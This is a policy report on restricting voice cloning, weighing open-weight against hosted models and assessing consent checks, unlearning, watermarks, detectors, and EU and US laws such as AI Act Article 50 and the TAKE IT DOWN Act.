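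Independent research also depends on open models. Turetzky and Adi could measure how little audio a clone needs because they could run four models tens of thousands of times under conditions they controlled. Few companies would allow that on a hosted service, and a company could change the model partway through the study.

These objections are strong against withholding a model or selling it only to approved customers, but much weaker against a consent check that anyone can take. Small providers, including the makers of Alania-2, already run such checks, so requiring them doesn't favour large firms much.

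### How much harm one more release adds

Suppose 10,000 people a year want to clone somebody without permission, and existing tools are good enough for 4,000 of them. A new open-weight model is easier to use, so the number who succeed rises to 4,400. Researchers who study open models call the 400 extra clones the release's marginal risk. These figures are invented, but they show why a developer can truthfully say that most of the harm would have happened anyway.

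If five more developers reason the same way and each adds 400 clones, the total reaches 6,400, though each developer caused only a small part of it. Each release also makes the next one look more harmless, because it becomes part of what already exists. Benefits have to be counted the same way, as additions to what already exists. If comparable models already serve honest users, a new one gives them little that they didn't have. A developer therefore can't count every audiobook and restored voice in the new model's favour while counting only the extra 400 clones against it.

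Nobody has measured how much any voice-cloning model is misused. VibeVoice came closest to a test, since Microsoft withdrew it within two weeks of publishing it, but the company released no data on the misuse. Police and consumer agencies don't record which model a criminal used, and victims rarely know.

When Alibaba published Qwen3-TTS, comparable open models probably did not exist, at least for casual speech, though the evidence is indirect. Baroudi and colleagues played listeners a real recording from a meeting and a clone speaking the same words, and asked which was real. Listeners would pick a perfect clone half the time. They picked clones from F5-TTS 1% of the time, clones from Chatterbox 9%, and clones from Qwen3-TTS 27% or 36%, depending on how the researchers supplied the reference clip.

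The test used only three listeners, all from one workplace, and 100 pairs of clips per system. An AI model that rated the same clips found Chatterbox about as convincing as Qwen3-TTS. The listeners also had the real recording for comparison and noticed that the clones lacked background noise and kept too steady a pace. Parents who come across a clip of the teacher have nothing to compare it with, so weaker models might fool them too. If so, a better model adds less harm than the percentages suggest.

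### Open models against hosted ones

Hosted services don't seem to match a target voice much better than free models do, which weakens the argument that restricting them would protect people. Alibaba's tests put its open Qwen3-TTS models ahead of MiniMax and ElevenLabs in all ten languages. In Italian, the similarity scores were 0.817 for the larger Qwen3-TTS model, 0.699 for MiniMax and 0.579 for ElevenLabs. But Alibaba chose the tests, and the ElevenLabs model dated from 2023. ActuIA's *Chatterbox* reports a similar result from Resemble, in which 63.75% of listeners preferred the company's open model to a proprietary one.

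Listeners in Müller and Choong's online game had more trouble detecting fake speech from commercial services than from flow-matching models such as F5-TTS. The newest hosted systems may be better still. Microsoft AI's *MAI Voice 2.1* reports a test with 4,000 listeners in which the system's speech was rated at least as human-like as real recordings 50.3% of the time. No independent study has tested the latest hosted and open models with the same listeners, so the size of any remaining gap between them is unknown.

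Ease of use matters as much to someone like the stranger. Using a hosted service takes a web browser and perhaps a few dollars. Chatterbox runs on an ordinary Windows, Mac or Linux computer with 5 to 6 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to The Decoder's *Chatterbox is a free open-source voice cloning model with emotional tone control*, and cloning a voice takes a few lines of code, which is simple for a programmer but off-putting for many other people. But anyone can put an open-weight model behind a website with an upload button, whose users then need no more skill than ElevenLabs customers.

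### Whether inconvenience deters anyone

No experiment has tested how many would-be abusers give up when cloning gets harder. The Grok episode is the best evidence available, though it concerns images. Services that undressed women in photographs, such as Clothoff, existed well before December 2025, but such pictures flooded X when its users could get one by typing a reply. Many of those users had probably never looked for a specialised service.

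Public humiliation was probably part of the attraction too, so convenience doesn't explain all of the surge. Nobody knows how many images people were already making elsewhere.

Extra effort probably deters people less when they have money at stake. The gang that used clones of a multinational firm's staff to steal millions could easily have spent a weekend installing software. But the audio for the false Biden call came from an ordinary commercial service, so even a paid operation may use the easiest tool. A pupil with a grudge or a stranger looking for a joke has less reason to persist. A restriction on hosted services would therefore protect the teacher better than it would protect a company's finance department.

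### Two school videos

One of OpenAI's examples was a young patient who had lost her fluent speech because of a brain tumour. Her doctors cloned her voice from a video she had recorded for a school project. The stranger also cloned a voice from a school video, and the model processes both requests in the same way. The requests differ in who made them and whether the speaker agreed, and a developer can't build a check for either into the sound processing.

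A developer can still separate copying a particular person's voice from the other things a speech model does. Of the five uses that OpenAI described in 2024, only translation and restoring a patient's voice depended on sounding like one individual. The others were reading material for children, spoken feedback for health workers, and distinctive voices for people who have never been able to speak. Invented voices could serve most of those purposes. For translation and voice restoration, the speaker is usually available to consent. Satire is a harder case because the person imitated would often refuse consent.

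Mistral, a French AI company, has put this separation into practice. It says customers of its hosted service can clone a voice from as little as three seconds of audio. It also published weights for the same speech model, Voxtral, but left out the encoder that turns a reference clip into something the model can use. vLLM's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603* explains that anyone who supplies a clip to this version gets an error message and has to use a preset voice. The free version is also for non-commercial use, according to Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model*, so the arrangement protects Mistral's revenue as well as the public.

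Alibaba published all the kinds of Qwen3-TTS model it describes, but it could have withheld those that clone a voice from a clip. Only five of the ten models can do this, and the rest use preset voices or voices designed from a description.

Leaving cloning out of an open model won't stop a determined specialist, who may be able to add it back, as Mikheev and colleagues and Dahan's group both added cloning to generators that lacked it. But few people have the skills to do this, so even if the model is downloaded ten million times, most of those copies won't be ready-made cloning tools. Honest users still get most of what they want from an open model.

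### Narrower restrictions

Developers don't have to choose between cloning anyone and cloning nobody. The table compares four partial restrictions on a hosted service.

| Restriction | Would it stop the stranger? | Who loses by it |
|---|---|---|
| Clone only verified speakers | Usually | Satirists, and patients who can no longer speak |
| Require a longer recording, partly live | Usually, because of the live part | Patients who can no longer speak |
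| Refuse to clone public figures | No | People who happen to sound like one |
| Offer only invented voices | Yes | Anyone who wants a copy of their own voice |

A minimum length alone is a poor safeguard. A two-minute minimum would have protected the teacher, whose video lasts 40 seconds, but not a podcaster. It would also exclude a patient whose family has only a few short clips of her. A live element provides most of the protection, so the recording can stay short. OpenAI needs only five seconds of actual speech alongside its consent recording.

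OpenAI proposed a "no-go voice list" in 2024 to block clones that sound too much like prominent people, and ElevenLabs already blocks some public figures. Such a list would have helped President Biden. It does nothing for the teacher, and a long one is hard to run because each new voice has to pass a comparison with every name on it. The software in the Alania-2 trial wrongly matched about one pair of different speakers in 220. If a service used it with a list of 1,000 people and the comparisons were independent, the chance that an ordinary customer would match somebody on the list would be

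$$1-\left(\frac{219}{220}\right)^{1000}\approx 0.99$$

The service would wrongly refuse almost every customer. To keep that to 1%, it would need a false match rate of about one in 100,000, and a threshold that strict would miss more real imitations of people on the list. Comparisons aren't fully independent, so the true refusal rate would be somewhat lower, but a short list of likely targets, such as candidates before an election, is still much more practical than a long one.

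Invented voices avoid the question of consent to a clone, and they suit customer service, audiobooks and game characters. But one could still resemble a real person by chance, and OpenAI warns that its voices may not be unique. A user could also describe the teacher's age, accent and pitch and keep generating voices until one sounded close to hers. Tang and Groh found that listeners sometimes mistake one real person for another with a similar background, so a voice made this way might convince people who don't know her.

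## What would enforcing a restriction require?

A restriction on cloning is easiest to enforce at a hosted service, because the operator can refuse a request before a clone exists, and a regulator can usually find the operator. Watermarks, detectors and takedown notices come later and miss many clones. If someone runs an open-weight model at home, few technical measures apply, and enforcement depends on finding that person or getting the clip removed.

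### Making a model forget a voice

A developer can try to remove a model's ability to imitate a particular person, which researchers call speaker unlearning. Deleting that person's recordings from the training data isn't enough, because a zero-shot model can copy a voice from a new clip even if it never trained on that voice. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025), the first paper on speaker unlearning for zero-shot systems, alters a model called Voicebox so that it no longer copies listed people's voices from clips but can still copy other people's.

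Researchers judge unlearning by speaker similarity. Clones made from ten seconds of speech usually score above 0.6, while a different speaker scored about 0.2 in the Alania-2 test. Unlearning the teacher's voice would mean lowering her clones' scores to about 0.2 without lowering the scores of anyone else's clones. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* also measures how random the substitute voices are. One reason to want randomness is that a fixed substitute would reveal who was on the list.

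Retraining a model for every request takes a lot of computation, and earlier methods worked only for people in the training data. *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) describes a way to suppress a voice without changing the model's weights. While the model generates speech, the software changes the internal signals that carry the speaker's identity and tries to preserve the rhythm and emotion. It suppressed both voices from the training data and voices the model had never processed. The teacher's voice is probably in the second group.

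The methods have not yet scaled to long lists of people. *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (2026) tested suppressing 1, 15 and 100 people in one open model, StyleTTS2. Suppression worked for up to 15, but with larger groups the worst outputs still resembled the person too closely. An average can hide such failures. For example, if unlearning lowered the average similarity to 0.2 but one output in a hundred still scored 0.6, the average would look excellent, but a stranger would need only one of the closer clips to imitate the person.

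In the same experiments, voices in the training data were harder to suppress than voices outside it. People whose recordings a developer used without asking may therefore be the hardest to protect afterwards. Fifteen people is also very few compared with the thousands of speakers that cloning models train on.

### Lists of blocked voices

A hosted service can compare each uploaded clip with a list of voices it refuses to clone. To protect people like the teacher, the list would have to be far longer than one of public figures. For illustration, suppose the false-match rate is one in 100,000 per comparison and the comparisons are independent. The share of honest uploads that the service wrongly blocks with 10,000 people on the list is

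$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000}\approx 0.095$$

With a million people on the list, the share is above 99.99%. Getting it back down to 1% would take a false-match rate of about one in 100 million, and a threshold that strict would let through many real copies of listed people.

A consent check avoids this problem because it compares the reference clip only with the person now speaking. A service could combine the two by sending a customer who matches the list to a live check instead of refusing them. But if the live check works, requiring it of everyone is simpler.

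The list is also a biometric database. To keep her voice from being cloned, the teacher would have to give a sample of it to every cloning company, or to one central body that they all trust. In Illinois each holder would need her written release, and in Europe her explicit consent, because the list exists to recognise her. The service would also have to scan the voices of people who aren't on the list. If the database leaked, a thief would have voice samples or embeddings for the people who most wanted protection. Deleting the recordings and keeping only embeddings would reduce the damage, but embeddings from different neural networks can't be compared, so the service would need new samples whenever it changed networks.

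### Noise added by the speaker

The teacher could instead use a tool such as SafeSpeech to add protective noise to her own recordings before posting them. To keep the noise faint, such tools typically limit the change at any instant to about 3% of the loudest level the file can hold.

*SceneGuard* (2025) argues that disturbances too faint to hear are inherently fragile under ordinary audio processing, which a social network may apply to every upload. It proposes adding audible background sound that suits the scene, such as street noise behind someone talking outdoors. Ordinary processing should be less likely to remove audible noise, but everyone who watches the school video would hear it.

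The best tools worked against most of the models that Jin and colleagues tried, but the teacher can't know which model a stranger will use, or update the noise in a video that other people have already saved. Relying on these tools also leaves the work to the person at risk, who would have to persuade the school, the pupils' parents and anyone else who might record her to use them too.

### Watermarks in the output

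A watermark is a signal hidden in generated audio that software can find later. It can show that a particular tool made a clip, but a clip without a watermark may still have come from a tool that doesn't add one.

Ordinary compression does little damage to a good watermark. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) tested three watermarks, including Meta's AudioSeal. The table gives the share of marked clips in which software still found the watermark.

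| Processing after marking | AudioSeal | WavMark | DeltaMark (the paper's own) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 100% | 96.7% | 100% |
| AAC | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One neural codec, at three settings | 55–91% | 0% | 96.5–99.5% |
| A second neural codec | 0% | 0% | 6.9% |

DeltaMark was more robust but raised false alarms on 0.2% to 1% of unmarked clips, while AudioSeal raised none. At a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, a platform that scans every upload would wrongly report 3,000 of every million genuine recordings as AI-generated.

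Other research groups report the same pattern. *NeuMark* (2026) found that older watermarks held up well under conventional processing but degraded severely under neural codecs. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) found that a watermark's survival depended heavily on which codec its developers had used in training. Training on the strongest recent codecs usually protected against older ones, but training on either of the two best codecs did not protect against the other. Developers therefore have to keep retraining their watermarks as new codecs appear, and clips they have already marked keep the old version.

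### Detecting fakes without a mark

Detectors look for traces of synthesis in the sound, so they don't need the toolmaker's cooperation. Researchers often score them by equal error rate, the error rate when a detector is set so that the share of fakes it misses equals the share of real recordings it wrongly flags. In July, *Teffic-Audio* (2026) reported an equal error rate of 1.454% across 14 test collections, the best result of any public system.

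Even that rate produces many false accusations when fakes are rare. Suppose a platform checks 100,000 clips and 1,000 of them are clones. The detector would catch about 985 clones and flag about 1,440 genuine recordings, so roughly three in five flagged clips would be genuine. The platform could choose a stricter setting to flag fewer genuine recordings, but it would then miss more clones.

Detectors do much worse on unfamiliar material. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) describes a test on fakes that people had actually circulated in 2024. The probability that a detector would rate a random fake as more suspicious than a random real recording fell by about half compared with earlier benchmarks. A drop that large would take a nearly perfect detector down to 0.5, which is chance. Those detectors are older than Teffic-Audio, but the underlying difficulty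 remains. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026), a detector's performance collapsed on eight speech systems that were not in its training data.

Compressing audio with neural codecs also made detectors that otherwise performed well sharply worse, according to *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026). The detectors affected most had been trained on codec-processed speech as examples of fakes. They had apparently learned to treat codec traces as a sign of fakery, so they also mistook more real speech for fake when it had only been compressed, as it might be by a voice-messaging app.

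A detector's result is therefore useful supporting evidence for the teacher but poor proof. The detector could label the stranger's clip real, which could make things worse for her, or label a pupil's genuine recording fake, which could help a teacher who really had shouted abuse. The school would do better to compare the clip with the original video, which contains the same frame but different words.

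### What survives a download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the user controls the software that runs it, so an enforcement measure lasts only if it is part of the weights or doesn't depend on the user.

| Measure | On a hosted service | After anyone can download the model |
|---|---|---|
| Consent check | Works, with some errors | Gone, unless a new host adds its own |
| Blocked-voice list | Practical only for short lists | Gone |
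| Unlearning while the model runs | Works in early tests | Depends on the user keeping it |
| Unlearning by changing the weights | Works for small groups | Stays, but further training may weaken it |
| Watermark added after generation | Works until processing damages it | Depends on the user keeping it |
| Watermark trained into the weights | Works until processing damages it | Stays, but further training may weaken it |
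| Protective noise and detectors | Imperfect | The same, since neither depends on the host |

The consent check, the strongest measure on a hosted service, is the first safeguard lost when a model is released openly. Developers of open models should therefore build whatever safeguards they can into the weights, or leave out the cloning component, as Mistral did. JD Supra's *EU AI Act* reports that the first draft of the European code on AI-generated content suggested encoding marks in the weights of open models. The final version recommends building the watermark into the model, according to the law firm PLMJ.

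A restriction could also apply to the sites that distribute models. They have staff, an address and a reputation to lose, and the stranger probably found his model through one. They can't sensibly judge whether a general cloning model is meant for misuse, but a fine-tuned clone imitates one person, whom the uploader usually names. A law could require the site to remove such a clone when that person asks, and to ask uploaders for evidence of consent first. Sites can already do some of this. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models made to depict real people, under pressure from payment companies and new laws.

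Removing a file from a site would still leave other copies, as happened with Microsoft's VibeVoice. The site can use digital fingerprints to find exact duplicates of the file, but not altered versions or copies on people's own computers.

### The European marking rules

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market, to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can recognise them. Providers must also make a way of detecting the mark available. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, list realistic speech in a specific person's voice among the outputs that need marking. They exempt voices that help disabled people communicate, so a clone that lets a patient speak in her old voice doesn't need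 a mark.

Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, and providers have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. A voluntary code of practice, published in June, gives more detail. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* explains that signatories must use at least two marking techniques for most content, such as signed metadata and a hidden watermark, because no single technique is good enough. They must also offer a detector, normally for free. Detecting content that has lost its marks is optional for now because the available tools aren't reliable enough.

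By 18 November the code had 266 signatories, according to the list kept by the European Commission (2026). OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Resemble AI signed the part for providers. ElevenLabs and Alibaba are not on the list. Signing is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must show regulators that their own methods are adequate.

Providers of open-source systems also have to mark output under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, but the guidelines don't extend this duty to someone who publishes only a component, such as a model that others build into a product. A developer that releases just a model's weights may therefore have no duty under Article 50, while a company that offers the same model through a website has to mark its output. A site that only hosts other people's files or clips doesn't have to mark them, though the European Commission encourages it to preserve any existing marks.

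National authorities enforce most of these rules, and the Commission's AI Office handles systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation, including the teacher, can complain. 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Poland's AI office as the first national body in the EU to be fully set up. The office opened on 28 October and can inspect companies, order them to stop using a system and fine them.

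The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small companies it is whichever is lower. A cloning start-up with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €60,000, which is still a serious sum for a company that size. The duty has applied to existing systems for only a few days, so nobody can yet judge how well it works.

### A label is not permission

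Article 50 also requires visible or audible labels on deepfakes, but this duty falls on whoever uses the system professionally. The guidelines' examples of use that needs no label include a deepfake that an individual makes in a personal capacity and spreads on social media. The stranger therefore probably doesn't have to label his clip, though the service he used has to mark it. If his account regularly earned money, the exemption would not apply. European data-protection law is stricter, because its household exemption no longer covers him once he posts the clip publicly. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Court of Justice could still interpret the AI Act's phrase "purely personal" more narrowly.

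Even if he labelled the clip, the label would tell the audience that the teacher didn't say the words, not that she had agreed to the use of her voice. The European Commission says that a mark or label should not influence the decision on whether content is illegal, and that whoever makes a deepfake still needs a legal basis for using the person's data and must respect their rights in their image and voice. The Italian broadcaster that dubbed Enrico Mentana lost even though it had used disclaimers.

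Consent doesn't replace a label either. If the teacher agrees to let her school use a clone of her in lesson videos, her rights are respected, but pupils could still think she recorded the videos herself, so the school would normally have to label them.

Legislators can require consent if they choose to. On 2 December 2026 the EU banned AI systems that create realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. According to Jarovsky (2026), *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, a provider breaks the ban if making such material is the system's purpose, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Fines reach €35 million or 7% of turnover, and releasing a system as open source is no defence.

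The ban covers audio, but only of someone engaged in sexually explicit activity, so a clone of the teacher reading an obscene story might fall outside it. The EU has no similar rule for ordinary voice clones. Such a rule would make a consent check compulsory in practice, because misuse by a stranger with a short clip is clearly foreseeable.

### Removal by platforms

In the United States, platforms that break the TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48-hour removal rule face a maximum penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026). A platform that ignored 100 valid requests could therefore owe more than $5 million. Victims can report platforms on a dedicated website. The FTC also sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer tools for undressing people in photographs, because the companies appeared to have no way for victims to request removal.

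The letters show how indirect the American approach is, since the complaint was that the companies lacked a removal process, not that they made the images without consent.

Whether a platform removes content depends heavily on the legal penalty for leaving it up. In 2024 researchers at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X. They reported half as copyright violations, and X removed them all within 25 hours. They reported the other half as non-consensual nudity, and X had removed none three weeks later. American copyright law gives platforms a strong incentive to respond to notices, and no federal law then did the same for intimate images. The test was small and used one platform and images of invented people, but it supports the view that voluntary policies are weak and that a deadline backed by penalties matters.

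The teacher's clip isn't intimate, so she would need the NO FAKES bill to pass, which would extend removal to replicas of any kind. In Europe, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to accept reports of illegal content. It also lists prominent marking of realistic fakes, whichever technology made them, among the measures the largest platforms can take against systemic risks.

### Phone calls

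The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, has acted faster on cloned voices than most agencies. A 1991 law forbids most calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed. In February 2024, weeks after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. People who receive such calls without having agreed to them can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate.

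The law on automated calls requires consent from the listener, not from the person whose voice is cloned. If voters had signed up for automated calls, it would have allowed calls to them in a clone of the president's voice, even if he objected. The law protects people from unwanted calls, and anyone whose voice is copied has to rely on other laws.

The New Hampshire case also shows that an agency can act against the company that carried the calls. Besides fining the political consultant, the FCC reached a $1 million settlement with the carrier, Lingo Telecom. Investigators could trace the calls because phone companies keep records of where each call entered the network. A New Hampshire jury acquitted the consultant of criminal charges in June 2025.

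The FTC has a rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies. In 2024 it proposed extending the rule to cover impersonating individuals, and to cover companies that supply tools they know, or have reason to know, customers will use for impersonation. The extension would apply to a careless cloning service more directly than a rule about calls would, but it is aimed at commercial fraud and would do little about a malicious joke.

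### Finding the stranger

Social networks have no equivalent of the telephone companies' tracing system. The new European marks don't provide one, because the European Commission says that marking should show how content was made, not who made it, and that providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. This protects the anonymity of dissidents and satirists as well as that of the stranger.

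A hosted service can still help, since it normally holds an email address, a payment record and a log of requests. After the Biden calls, the audio-security company Pindrop identified ElevenLabs' software as the probable source, and ElevenLabs suspended the account. In the teacher's case, somebody would have to work out which service made the clip, and a court would usually have to order that service to name its customer. Services could make this possible without attaching a name to every clip by keeping logs for a fixed period and allowing access only by court order. A free account with a false email address would not identify the user, which is an argument for stricter identity checks on cloning than on ordinary text-to-speech.

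If the stranger lives abroad, the teacher could win a judgment at home and still have to ask a court in his country to enforce it. That rarely makes sense for a claim worth a few thousand dollars. Foreign companies are easier to pressure because they need customers, payment processors and web hosts. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 "undressing" websites in August 2024, several of them based overseas. By mid-2025, according to his office, ten of the sites had gone offline or become inaccessible in California.
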